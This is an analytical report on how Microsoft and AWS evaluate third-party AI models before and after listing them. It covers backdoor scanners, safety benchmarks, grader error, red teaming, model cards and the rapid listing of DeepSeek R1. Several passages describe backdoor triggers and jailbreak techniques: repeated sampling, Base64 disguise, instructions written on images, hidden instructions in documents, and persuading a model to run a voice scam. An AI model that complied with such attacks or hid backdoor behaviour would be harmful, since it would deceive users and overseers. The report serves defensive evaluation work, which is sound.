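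Other research suggests that looser triggers are a serious problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test used plain sampling rather than Microsoft's full procedure, so it doesn't measure the scanner's failure rate, but it casts doubt on how often poisoned models leak their triggers. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues reconstructed meaning-based triggers in toy models, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

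Defenders can fail to find a backdoor's trigger even when they know what misbehaviour it causes. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and assumed that the defender knew which misbehaviour to look for. Their most successful search ranked about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, by how often each produced the misbehaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. This overstates a defender's chances when the trigger is a longer phrase, because a defender could try every token in a model's vocabulary but couldn't count on having the right phrase on the list. They concluded that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

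Microsoft presented its scanner as research and did not say it was using the scanner on Foundry's catalog. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't run it on a closed model. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defence. Ordinary safety tests are a poor substitute because testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to include it in their prompts.

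## Testing model behaviour for safety

File scans reveal little about what a model will write, so testers also have to send it prompts and judge the answers. Microsoft has done this for some of the third-party models it sells, and it ranks selected models on a safety leaderboard for customers. Microsoft and AWS also offer tools for customers to run their own tests, but these tools aren't evidence that either company tested a model before listing it.

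### How a safety evaluation works

Testers first decide which harms to look for, then write or borrow prompts to elicit them. Microsoft now uses *HarmBench*, a public benchmark by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), for its leaderboard. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote 510 harmful behaviours by hand. These cover cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities and a catch-all category called general harm.

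Requests make better safety tests when a search engine can't easily answer them. Anyone can find papers on making cocaine online, so a model does little extra harm by repeating them. Mazeika and colleagues contrast this with a user who supplies several such papers and asks which method would be easiest to carry out at home without getting caught. A hundred of their prompts, which they call contextual, come with supporting text.

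Badly chosen prompts can make a safe model look dangerous. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, a team of Microsoft researchers and staff, examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another group's study. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten dealt with political activities, and the team thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them. They considered seven borderline and two clearly acceptable.

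Testers must also choose whether to leave the content filters on. If they do, a low rate of harmful answers could be due to the model or the filter. Testing with the filters off measures the model itself, which is more useful when deciding whether to list it. Microsoft tested MAI-Image-1, one of its own image models, both ways. It found that the unfiltered model could produce some harmful images, then tested it again with the filters on.

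Mazeika and colleagues found that the maximum answer length could change the measured attack success rate by up to 30%, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens. Microsoft doesn't give the length it uses in its description of its leaderboard.

People can grade a few hundred of the model's answers, but large evaluations usually rely on an automated grader, often another language model. HarmBench tested graders on three difficult kinds of answer: a refusal followed by the harmful content, a random harmless paragraph, and a harmful answer to a different request. Many of the graders from earlier research did badly. For copyright violations, HarmBench used a program that checks whether the model has reproduced the protected text.

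Grading errors affect the final figure in a predictable way. Suppose a model gives harmful answers at a true rate *a*. The grader catches a share *t* of these and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless answers. On average, the reported rate will be:

*t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

If 10% of a model's answers are harmful, and the grader catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the harmless ones, it will correctly flag 9% of all answers and wrongly flag another 9%. The reported rate is then 18%, nearly double the true rate.

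A grader's errors matter more when they differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example of two models that both answer harmfully half the time. The grader is 80% accurate on each but makes different kinds of mistakes, so the models' reported rates of harmful answers average 46% and 60%. They also report that two graders often marked one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

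### What an attack success rate can settle

Safety tests usually produce an attack success rate, the share of adversarial test prompts that get a harmful answer. If 46 of 200 such prompts succeed against a model, the rate is 23%. Another 200 prompts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. The 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.23 × 0.77 ÷ 200), or about 6 percentage points, so the underlying rate is probably between 17% and 29%. If a second model gave 36 harmful answers to 200 prompts (18%), the five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

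Attackers can also try again. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of ten tries will succeed about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Testers could therefore truthfully report an attack success rate of 5% or 40% for the same model, depending on whether they counted single tries or sets of ten.

Some published comparisons give one attack more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study in which a new attack on Meta's Llama 2 succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31%. The researchers had generated 392 answers to each request for the new attack but only one for the old. With 392 independent tries, an attack that has a 1% chance of working on each try would succeed at least once in 98% of cases.

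Repeating a request can be an effective way to get a harmful answer from a model. Another study had tested 160 undisguised prompts on a smaller version of Llama 2, with one answer per prompt, and reported a 31% success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues generated 50 answers to each prompt, with the model's randomness set high, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the prompts. The best purpose-built attack in the original study had an 88% success rate. The two teams used different graders, so the figures aren't exactly comparable.

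Developers' safety results can also differ sharply from a catalog's. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, succeeded at most 2% of the time. Microsoft's catalog page for the model, *grok-4-20-reasoning*, warns that jailbreaks are more likely to succeed on it than on other models Microsoft sells directly. The two companies presumably used different attacks, settings or graders.

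A company needs a pass mark to decide whether a model's rate of harmful answers is low enough to list it, and the pass mark has to specify how testers count those answers. The table applies three invented rules to the model that gave 46 harmful answers to 200 prompts.

| Invented rule for listing | Figure that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate of 25% or less | 23% | Listed |
| Measured rate of 20% or less | 23% | Refused |
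| Top of the 95% range at 25% or less | About 29% | Refused |

The number of tries can also change the decision. Under a 10% limit, the model with a 5% chance per try would pass if testers tried each prompt once but fail if they tried each one ten times.

Some companies propose numerical rules. *Proprietary Problems* (2026), a report from Cisco, which sells AI security products, compares single-prompt attacks with attacks spread over a conversation. It suggests a manual review of any model for which the success rates of the two kinds of attack differ by more than 15 percentage points. This rule makes it clear when to review a model, but someone would still have to decide what happens to the model afterwards.

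### Microsoft's safety leaderboard

Sarah Bird, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, told the *Financial Times* in June 2025 that the company would soon add a safety ranking to its model leaderboard, which already covered quality, cost and speed. According to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety*, the leaderboard was likely to influence what customers bought through Microsoft. The safety ranking opened as a public preview on 20 June and was still in preview in April 2026.

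Microsoft uses three public benchmarks and divides HarmBench into three parts, so customers can see five separate rankings:

| Ranking | Benchmark | What Microsoft measures | Better result | Content filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful behaviour | HarmBench | Share of harmful requests that succeed | Lower | Off |
| Contextually harmful behaviour | HarmBench | The same, for requests with supporting text | Lower | Off |
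| Copyright violations | HarmBench | The same, for requests for protected text | Lower | Off |
| Toxicity detection | ToxiGen | How well the model recognises hateful sentences | Higher | Off |
| Knowledge in sensitive domains | WMDP | Share of questions answered correctly | Lower | On |

Only HarmBench counts towards the overall safety ranking. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025), Microsoft's launch post, says the company combines the rates for the three parts but doesn't give their weights. HarmBench has 200 standard behaviours and 100 in each of the other two groups. If a model's rates were 10% for the standard behaviours and 40% and 4% for the other two groups, the average of the three would be 18%, but the rate over all 400 prompts would be 16%. Copyright has a third of the weight in the first figure and a quarter in the second,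 so reciting song lyrics could hurt a model's ranking as much as helping with a cyberattack.

Microsoft sends the HarmBench requests without any attack strategy, so the "attack success rate" on the leaderboard measures how often a model complies with direct requests. A model that refuses these but complies when a simple trick is used would still rank well. However, Microsoft's *grok-4.3*, the catalog page for a later xAI model, describes the leaderboard's chart as showing "jailbreak success rates". Either Microsoft has changed the test since April 2026 or the page uses the term loosely.

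ToxiGen contains hateful and harmless sentences about 13 minority groups, and many of the sentences have no obvious slurs. The model has to flag the hateful ones. Its F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged sentences that are hateful, with recall, the share of hateful sentences it flags. If there are 100 hateful sentences and the model flags 80 sentences, of which 60 are hateful, precision is 75%, recall is 60%, and the F1 score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67.

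A model with a high F1 score for recognising hate speech might still write it on request. Enkrypt AI's *Why LLM Safety Leaderboards Matter* (2025) makes this criticism, which is fair, although Enkrypt AI runs a rival leaderboard. The score is more useful to a customer who wants to use the model as a moderator.

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. A higher score means the model has more hazardous knowledge, which is a worse safety result. *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, another page in Microsoft's catalog, gives a score of 85.2% on the biology questions, apparently from xAI's own tests. Random guessing would score about 25%.

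WMDP measures knowledge and doesn't show whether a model would help someone build a weapon. A knowledgeable model may refuse requests that a less knowledgeable one would try to answer. The test also tends to penalise models that are good at science. Microsoft's quality ranking includes a chemistry benchmark, so learning more chemistry could raise a model's quality score and worsen its WMDP result. Microsoft leaves its default filters on for WMDP, but they probably make little difference because they cover violence, self-harm, sexual content and hate.

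Enkrypt AI also objects that the leaderboard has no confidence intervals. At a rate of 23%, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points for the 200 standard prompts and about 8 for the 100 contextual prompts. Models a few places apart may therefore be equally safe. Microsoft acknowledges that no single public benchmark can fully represent a system's safety and that the results may overestimate or underestimate how safe a model is in practice.

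### Which models have scores and who can see them

Microsoft includes only a selection of general-purpose text models on its leaderboard, and gives priority to Azure Direct models. This leaves out most of the catalog's roughly 11,000 models. Image generators and specialised models, such as those for protein folding, aren't eligible.

A model can be in the catalog before Microsoft has published any results for it. According to Microsoft's instructions for using the leaderboard, a model with no "Benchmarks" tab doesn't have published results yet. A published safety score therefore can't be a general condition of listing, though Microsoft may run the same tests privately beforehand.

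Microsoft says the benchmarks it chooses must address "high-priority risks". It gives no maximum attack success rate for models. Liu suggests that customers pick the highest-quality model that "still meets a defined safety threshold", but leaves them to define the threshold.

Customers need a paid Azure subscription to open the leaderboard, and a free trial isn't enough. They also have to check whether a higher or lower number is safer, because the method page describes attack success rates, where lower is safer, but the instructions describe "normalized indexes" on which a higher safety score is better. Microsoft presumably converts one into the other.

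Microsoft doesn't appear to publish the scores outside the portal, but Stanford University publishes HarmBench results for several of the same developers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, collected these results in November 2025 for *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), so they don't cover the newest models. The safest score is 1.

| Model | Developer | HarmBench | Average of five safety benchmarks |
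|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 0.40 | 0.84 |

A pass mark of 0.8 would admit all five models if applied to their average scores, but would exclude three if applied to HarmBench alone. The averages are all between 0.84 and 0.98 because every model scored at least 0.92 on each of the other four benchmarks. On HarmBench, the best score is more than twice the worst.

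These figures can't substitute for Microsoft's. The Stanford tests also use direct requests, but with a different grader, according to *HarmBench*, a page from the research group Stanford AIMS. The page marks the benchmark as saturated, which usually means the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. HarmBench may still identify unusually weak models, which is arguably what an admission test needs to do.

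### What human red teaming adds

A benchmark can only measure harms that someone has already thought of and written prompts for. Red teamers can look for new ones, follow up on a suspicious answer and combine several weaknesses. Microsoft has had an AI Red Team since 2018. When it plans an operation, the team starts from a harm that could happen in the real world and works backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it, or an ordinary user might by accident (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*).

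A model's capabilities also affect the test plan. A large model may understand instructions written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and numbers, so an attacker could disguise a harmful request this way. Trying this on a small model that can't read Base64 would waste time. The group also found that larger versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 were generally better at following instructions, which may have made them easier to jailbreak.

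In one operation, the group tested a model that accepts text and images. The model usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but often complied when the testers wrote malicious instructions on an image. Microsoft's leaderboard would not show this weakness, because it covers text models and leaves out the 110 HarmBench behaviours that use images.

In another operation, the red team tested whether a leading language model could run a scam. They assured the model that nobody would be harmed, described ways of persuading people, and connected it to speech software so that it could talk to a victim. The test showed how someone could build a working scam from the model with readily available tools, whereas a standard set of prompts might have shown only that it would write a dishonest message.

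The group often finds that simple methods like these work as well as mathematical attacks that adjust a prompt automatically. It uses PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that Microsoft developed for automated testing, to test more widely. People still have to choose the targets and recognise harms that no grader has been set up to detect.

Red teaming results are harder to judge against a pass mark. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists but may not show how often it would matter, and testers may find no weakness only because they ran out of time. Microsoft's AI Red Team identifies risks and leaves the fixes to product teams. If the model came from another company, Microsoft can ask the developer for a fix, retrain the model if it has the rights and the files, add its own safeguards or decide not to list the model.

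By October 2024, the group had tested over 100 products, including both models and complete applications, in more than 80 operations. It is unclear how many of the models came from other developers. Microsoft says the group's testing increased by half in the company's latest reporting year. Microsoft has also worked with ten outside firms that specialise in general AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes with expertise in areas such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It describes this work as testing of its own AI technologies, so the outside experts may not have tested many third-party models.

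### Tests before listing

Besides the AI Red Team's testing, Microsoft's central teams evaluate high-impact technologies, including "more capable general-purpose models". They have been adding public benchmarks to an internal platform, on subjects including biology research, AI agents, AI companionship, hazardous content and the fair representation of people. Many Azure Direct models seem to qualify for these tests, but Microsoft doesn't say that each one must go through them.

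The evidence is better for some individual models. Microsoft said in *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* that it had put the model through "a suite of safety tests and compliance checks". Its catalog page, *Grok 4* (2025), reports that the model scored lower than other Azure Direct models on "safety and jailbreak benchmarks", so Microsoft's evaluation probably went beyond the direct requests on the leaderboard. Microsoft listed the model despite the lower scores, and the page gives neither the scores nor a pass mark.

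### Tests that customers run

Foundry's risk and safety evaluations help customers test their own applications. A version of GPT-4o that Microsoft has trained further plays the attacker in a set of test conversations with the application. A second GPT-4o model then labels each answer and gives a reason for the label. Microsoft says the tool covers hate and unfairness, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material and attempts to jailbreak the application. The jailbreak attempts include indirect ones, where someone hides instructions in a document or e-mail that the application reads.

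The tool and the leaderboard cover different risks. HarmBench has no separate category for self-harm, and the tool's list doesn't include knowledge of biological or chemical weapons. A customer's result also depends on the instructions, documents and filters in its application, so it can differ considerably from Microsoft's result for the same model.

For each type of risk, Microsoft compared the automated grader's labels with people's on 500 English texts, 250 images generated from text and 250 examples that combined text and images. The labels rated severity from 0 to 7, and Microsoft counted how often they were identical, within one level and within two. It reports a high rate of matches for sexual content and self-harm and lower rates for violence and for hate and unfairness, but doesn't give the percentages.

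The widest tolerance counts labels up to two levels apart as a match. If the person and the grader both picked levels at random on the eight-level scale, they would still match 53% of the time, because 34 of the 64 possible pairs are that close. Labels of 3 and 5 would also match, even though they might fall on opposite sides of the customer's limit.

Microsoft acknowledges other problems with the comparison. The people and the grader used different versions of the guidelines, which differed most on hate and unfairness. Each example was a single exchange, so the results may not apply to longer conversations. A set with many obviously harmless examples would also make agreement look better than it is. Microsoft advises customers to have people review the results and warns that the grader may sometimes label severe violence as "low" or "very low".

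Customers who want more varied attacks can use Foundry's AI Red Teaming Agent. Microsoft built it on PyRIT and gave it more than 20 attack strategies. Microsoft's AI Red Team also uses PyRIT heavily, but its tests can differ from the ones customers run.

Amazon's equivalent is Model Evaluation on Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Documentation* describes it as a way to choose the best model for a particular use. The automatic version runs a model on prepared datasets and measures accuracy, robustness and toxicity. Customers can also set up human reviews with their own data for qualities that are harder to score, such as whether an answer suits a company's brand. The reviewers can be the customer's own employees or a team that AWS hires and manages.

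AWS leaves the choice of model to the customer, and the documentation describes no test that AWS runs before listing a model. Amazon's 2023 account of its risk evaluations covered only its own Titan models. A customer could use the Bedrock tool to compare two third-party models for toxicity, but only after AWS had decided to offer them.

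## The documentation that comes with a listed model

Customers who don't test a model themselves have to rely on the documents attached to its listing. The main one is the model card, which describes the model's uses, limits and test results. Developers often publish a card with a new model, and Microsoft and AWS then add their own pages to their catalogs. Microsoft's template for the cards in its catalog has separate tabs for details, benchmark results and the licence.

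### What the Llama and Mistral cards contain

Meta released Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model that accepts text and images, in April 2025. Microsoft's Foundry card for it, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, dates from March 2026 and covers topics from training data to red teaming. Microsoft's *Mistral Large 24.11*, a card from October 2025, uses the same template for an older model by the French company Mistral AI, but most of its fields are blank. On Bedrock, AWS's *Mistral Large* covers a version from February 2024.

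| | Llama 4 Scout on Foundry | Mistral Large 24.11 on Foundry | Mistral Large on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Commercial and research use in 12 languages, such as chat and questions about images | Blank, though the card lists capabilities | "Complex enterprise tasks" |
| Known limits | A general warning about inaccurate or objectionable answers; tested with up to five images | Blank | None given |
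| Developer's safety results | A description of the tests, without figures | Blank | None given |
| Cloud company's safety results | None on the card | None on the card | None on the card |
| Licence and use policy | Meta's community licence and acceptable use policy | "Custom" licence; use policy blank | Link to AWS's page of third-party licences |
| Developer's own documents | References to Meta's README file and developer guide | Blank | Link to Mistral's list of models |

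The Llama 4 model card describes Meta's safety tests. Meta assessed whether the models could meaningfully help someone plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack, and whether they could automate cyberattacks. Experts also checked for child-safety risks. The card doesn't report the results of any of these tests, or how often Llama 4 Scout gives harmful answers. It does report Scout's score of 74.3 on MMLU Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and an estimated 1,354 tons of greenhouse gas emissions from its training.

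Safety figures from Meta might not have applied to Foundry anyway. For common uses such as chatbots, Meta tested its models together with Llama Guard 3, its own content filter. Foundry's serverless deployments use Microsoft's filter by default, so the customer gets a different combination from the one Meta tested.

The "known limitations" field for Llama 4 is mostly about Meta's commitment to free expression. Customers can learn more from the section on refusals, where Meta says it worked to make the model refuse fewer harmless requests. Meta's suggested system prompt (standing instructions for the model) includes an instruction not to refuse questions about political and social issues, which a bank setting up a help desk would probably want to change.

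The card for Mistral Large 24.11 has the notice "The provider has not supplied this information" in 17 fields, including safety techniques, safety evaluations, known limitations and the acceptable use policy. Scout's card has it in only two, the fields for a sample response and a public summary of the training data.

Microsoft's cards for *Mistral Small* and *Mistral Large (2407)* have the same gaps as the one for Mistral Large 24.11 on safety evaluations, limitations and acceptable use. The Mistral Small card mentions "efficient guardrails baked in the model" and an optional safe mode, but gives no evidence of how well either works.

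AWS's card for Mistral Large is mainly a guide to using the service, with regions, service tiers and sample code. Its template has no fields for safety results or limitations. Microsoft's blank fields are more useful to a careful customer than having no fields, because they show that information is missing.

Bedrock also has the current models from both developers. AWS's index of Llama models, *Meta*, includes Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Its index of Mistral models, *Mistral AI*, includes Mistral Large 3, which Mistral released in December 2025. Both indexes describe each model in one sentence and link to its card. The card for Mistral Large has the same layout as the one for Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite, so the cards for these newer models probably contain the same kinds of information.

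### Who wrote the text

Meta seems to have written most of the text on Scout's card. The text refers to Meta in the third person but sometimes slips into the first, as in "Meta uses the learnings to improve our benchmarks". Someone apparently replaced "we" with "Meta" in Meta's own description and missed a few places.

The Mistral cards also show signs of editing. A paragraph about Microsoft's content filter appears under "Safety techniques" for Mistral Large (2407) but under "Out of scope use cases" for Mistral Large 24.11, where it makes no sense. Microsoft most likely sorted older text into a new template. If so, a blank field may only mean that the older text didn't cover the subject, and Microsoft may never have asked Mistral to fill it in.

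Even the catalogs' promotional descriptions may come from the developer. Microsoft's *Mistral-Large-3* and AWS's *Mistral Large 3 and Ministral 3 family now available first* (2025) both recommend the model for "production-grade assistants" and "retrieval-augmented systems". Microsoft then adds "multimodal applications", while AWS adds "complex enterprise workflows". The companies probably worked from the same material. Microsoft also says the model breaks down less often than most of its peers "across a wide range of evaluations", but doesn't name the evaluations or who ran them.

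The catalogs differ on some basic facts. For Mistral Large 3, AWS lists a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 256,000 tokens, while Microsoft lists 128,000.

Microsoft's pages differ even more on Scout. The card lists a context window of 10 million tokens and 12 supported languages, but Microsoft's list of partner and community models gives 128,000 tokens and only English. A likely explanation is that the card describes the model as Meta released it, while the list describes the service Microsoft runs. If so, a customer who read only the card could plan for 78 times as much text as the service accepts. The card's safety text also describes Meta's release, so it could mislead customers in the same way.

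### An Azure Direct listing and a partner listing

Scout and Maverick make a good comparison because Meta developed and released them together. Microsoft made both available as serverless models on 14 April 2025, nine days after Meta's release. It now lists Maverick as an Azure Direct model and Scout as a partner and community model. According to Microsoft's general statements about the two categories, it has evaluated Maverick but not Scout.

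Microsoft reviews Azure Direct models under its Responsible AI standards, but it doesn't emphasize this where customers would first see it. Microsoft's *Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct-FP8* opens with four other advantages of Azure Direct models: security and management by Microsoft, simpler operations, access to new models, and cost control.

The equivalent text for Scout includes the claim that "each model is validated and maintained by its respective provider". Microsoft's *mistral-medium-2505* repeats the claim for another partner model, Mistral Medium 3. The claim is stronger than the "typically validated" in Microsoft's documentation, and customers are more likely to read the listing than the documentation.

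Scout's card is also useful to someone considering Maverick, because Meta wrote one account of its safety work for the whole Llama 4 family and the card has capability scores for both models. But Meta ran all its reported tests on versions that store each parameter in 16 bits, and the Maverick model that Microsoft sells directly is a compressed version, FP8, which uses eight. Meta says that the FP8 version maintains quality, and any effect on safety may be small. Microsoft could settle both questions by publishing its own test results for that version.

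A partner listing can point customers to much better documentation if the developer has written it. Claude Mythos Preview is a restricted model that Anthropic offers mainly for defensive cybersecurity. Microsoft says it has not evaluated the model, but for guidance on responsible use it directs customers to Anthropic's system card, a longer report on the model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. A model's category determines who is responsible for it, but doesn't reliably indicate how much a customer can find out about it.

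### Serverless and Marketplace listings on Bedrock

AWS provides the model cards for Bedrock's serverless models, while providers supply the information pages for their Bedrock Marketplace models. AWS suggests that Marketplace applicants include a link to API documentation, but it doesn't ask them for a model card. API documentation explains how to connect software to a model and needn't cover how the model behaves.

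AWS's rules for its general store, AWS Marketplace, are stricter. If they also apply to Bedrock Marketplace, a small developer would have to describe its model's training data, known limitations and performance. AWS's own card for Mistral Large includes none of this information.

This may seem backwards, because serverless models are AWS's main selection. AWS may collect the same information from Mistral privately, or assume that customers already know a prominent developer and can find its documents. But the link on the Mistral Large card leads to a general list of models, so a customer would still have to find the right version and then look for any safety results.

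### Amazon's documents for its own models

Amazon publishes far more about the models it develops. For Nova 2 Lite, a model that reads text, images and video, customers can consult four documents:

- the catalog card, in AWS's *Amazon*, with the same kind of technical information as the card for Mistral Large
- an AI Service Card, AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025), on uses, limits, design and testing
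- a technical report from Amazon on the whole Nova 2 family, which also serves as a model card
- a report on dangerous capabilities by Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework*

The catalog cards for Nova 2 Lite and Mistral Large both have a link labelled "model/service card". The Nova 2 Lite link leads to the AI Service Card, and the Mistral Large link leads to the developer's list.

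AWS (2024) describes service cards as a single place to find a service's intended uses and limitations, the design choices behind it and advice on getting good results. The cards it announced at the time covered only Amazon's own models, including Nova and Titan.

The Nova 2 Lite card includes details that would help a customer choose a model. The model isn't designed to give opinions or specialised advice in fields such as medicine, law or finance. It supports more than 200 languages, but Amazon intends its guardrails only for the 15 languages it has optimised the model for. A company building a chatbot in Swahili would need to know that, and could easily miss it if it tested only English prompts. Customers also can't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, which AWS tells them to consider if they need to audit how it reached an answer.

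AWS lists several kinds of testing on the card, including automated and manual red teaming. Outside firms took part, and specialists tested areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For AWS to count an answer as effective, a skilled human evaluator must find that it doesn't contradict the prompt, contains no toxic or unsafe language, includes the key information and is well organised. This definition isn't a pass mark, because AWS leaves customers to decide what share of answers must meet it.

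The documents also have gaps. The service card includes a public summary of the training data, which the EU's AI Act requires from developers of general-purpose models. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, gave this summary a C+ in its assessment, *Nova 2 Lite*. Krishna and colleagues published their report in January 2026, the month after the model's launch, so it wasn't available when the first customers chose the model.

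AWS didn't train Mistral's models, so it would be unfair to expect AWS to know as much about them as about Nova. But AWS does have a format for explaining a model's limits to customers. It could ask other developers to fill in a similar card, or at least link to the most informative document each one has published.

### Whether developers have to supply a card

Neither company appears to have a public rule requiring developers to provide a model card or safety results before a model joins the main selection. Microsoft's blank cards are good evidence that a model can stay listed without a completed public card. But Mistral could still have given Microsoft test results in confidence, or Microsoft could have asked developers for more on newer models than on older ones.

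When AWS added Mistral Large 3 and 17 other open-weight models in December 2025, it said that it expands its "curated selection" based on "customer needs and technological advancements". This is the closest AWS comes to publishing a criterion for serverless models, and it concerns demand and capability. The criterion doesn't specify how promising a model has to be or what the developer has to disclose.

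Neither catalog requires developers to publicly disclose their training data. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores AI developers on how much they reveal. Its *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 index, gives Mistral a zero for disclosing how it acquires data. Mistral writes on its help page, "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Microsoft and Amazon both list its models anyway. At least some of the blanks on Microsoft's cards therefore reflect Mistral's policy, not just careless editing.

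A licence is the document most likely to be compulsory in practice. Microsoft's customers accept licence terms before using a serverless model, and AWS's cards link to the terms. A licence also protects the cloud company by establishing that it may offer the model and that customers may use it.

Licence terms can matter as much as test results. Mistral Large 3 is available under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withholds certain rights from people domiciled in the EU and companies with their main place of business there, though it exempts end users of products that contain the model. Llama 4 Scout's card lists this restriction under "Distribution channels", well away from the acceptable use policy, so a European company could read the sections on intended use and safety and still miss it.

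### Whether the developer and customer know enough

The usual defence of these arrangements is that the developer knows the model better than the cloud company does, and the customer knows more about what it will be used for. The cloud company can pass on the developer's account of the model and provide testing tools, but it can't anticipate every use.

AWS's Nova 2 Lite card illustrates the customer's advantage with two hypothetical applications that e-mail summaries of meetings. One works from an automatic transcript, so it has to cope with transcription errors. The other works from notes that participants type, which may contain spelling mistakes and conflicting accounts of the group's decisions. The same model could do well in one application and badly in the other, and a general test wouldn't show the customer which.

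The 15-language limit on Nova's guardrails supports the other half of the defence, because Amazon already knew which languages it had optimised for, while an outside tester would have had to try dozens to find out.

Mistral Large 24.11 is a harder case because its card lacks the developer's part of the documentation. A furniture shop that wanted to use the model for customer service could ask it 200 typical questions and count the bad answers, which would give the shop a reasonable idea of everyday problems. But the shop wouldn't learn from the card which attacks Mistral had tried, where the model was weak, or which uses Mistral prohibited. Its staff could look for this information elsewhere, or run Foundry's tests and hope that the standard attacks covered the main weaknesses.

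The shop is also unlikely to employ anyone who can judge whether an answer about a pathogen would help an attacker. Meta and Amazon both used specialists for this kind of risk. The risk also has little to do with the customer's business, since a stranger could misuse a furniture chatbot or a legal one in much the same way. Leaving such tests to customers means many would have to repeat the same difficult work, and most of them probably won't.

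Microsoft is better placed to run these tests once and share the results. It already does this for the models on its safety leaderboard, so it has the general expertise. It could reasonably worry that customers would treat a good score as a guarantee, or that the score wouldn't apply to their own settings. Publishing the test conditions with the score would address much of both concerns, and the score would still give customers more information than a blank field.

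Microsoft could also improve the notice on its cards with very little effort. "The provider has not supplied this information" could mean that the developer tested its model thoroughly and kept the results private, or that it never tested the model. Microsoft could require developers to state which is true, without setting a pass mark or running any tests itself.

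## How DeepSeek R1 was admitted to both catalogs

Microsoft and Amazon both listed DeepSeek R1 in early 2025, so their statements about the same open-weight model can be compared. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January and said it performed as well as OpenAI's o1 (DeepSeek, 2025). Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. DeepSeek published the code and weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify the model and use it commercially, so neither cloud company needed DeepSeek's agreement to list it.

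Price was an obvious reason for customers to want R1. Amazon later described DeepSeek's models as "reportedly 90-95% more affordable" than comparable ones. R1's release wiped nearly $600 billion off the chipmaker Nvidia's market value, according to The Verge's *Inside Microsoft’s quick embrace of DeepSeek*.

### How quickly the listings came

Microsoft listed R1 on 29 January, nine days after the model's release, and announced it in *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (2025). People familiar with the work told The Verge that chief executive Satya Nadella and other senior leaders had moved fast to get engineers to test and deploy the model. The engineers also had to set up the service in those nine days, so the testers may have had much less than nine days to do their work.

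Nine days is enough for automated tests, since a computer can send a model thousands of prompts in a few hours. Open-ended red teaming is harder to speed up, because people need time to learn how a new model behaves and to follow up on what they find.

Amazon followed a day later. AWSInsider's *DeepSeek AI on AWS When to Use Bedrock or SageMaker* (2025) cites the AWS posts of 30 January that announced R1 in Bedrock Marketplace and in SageMaker JumpStart, another AWS model catalog. Customers using either catalog had to deploy the model on their own endpoints. AWS added R1 as a serverless Bedrock model on 10 March, 49 days after the model's release, and announced it in *DeepSeek-R1 is available fully-managed in Amazon Bedrock* (2025).

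Amazon therefore had more than five extra weeks before it ran R1 as a shared service. It hasn't said how it used that time. Safety tests may have taken some of it, and engineering may have too, because R1 has 671 billion parameters and AWS had to serve it to many customers at once.

Customers were running versions of R1 on Amazon's machines well before March. Amazon said thousands of customers had deployed R1 models through Custom Model Import since late January. According to AWS, customers could import R1 itself or its "distilled" versions, smaller models trained to imitate it, but Amazon doesn't say how many chose each. By the time Amazon decided on the serverless listing, rejecting R1 would have done little to keep determined customers from using it.

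### What Microsoft said it had checked

In its January announcement, Microsoft said R1 had "undergone rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations" and mentioned automated assessments of the model's behaviour and extensive security reviews. *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (Foley, 2025) quotes a slightly different description that Microsoft officials gave that week: "automated red teaming, content safety integration, and security scanning". "Content safety integration" presumably means connecting the model to Microsoft's content filter, which is a safeguard, not a test.

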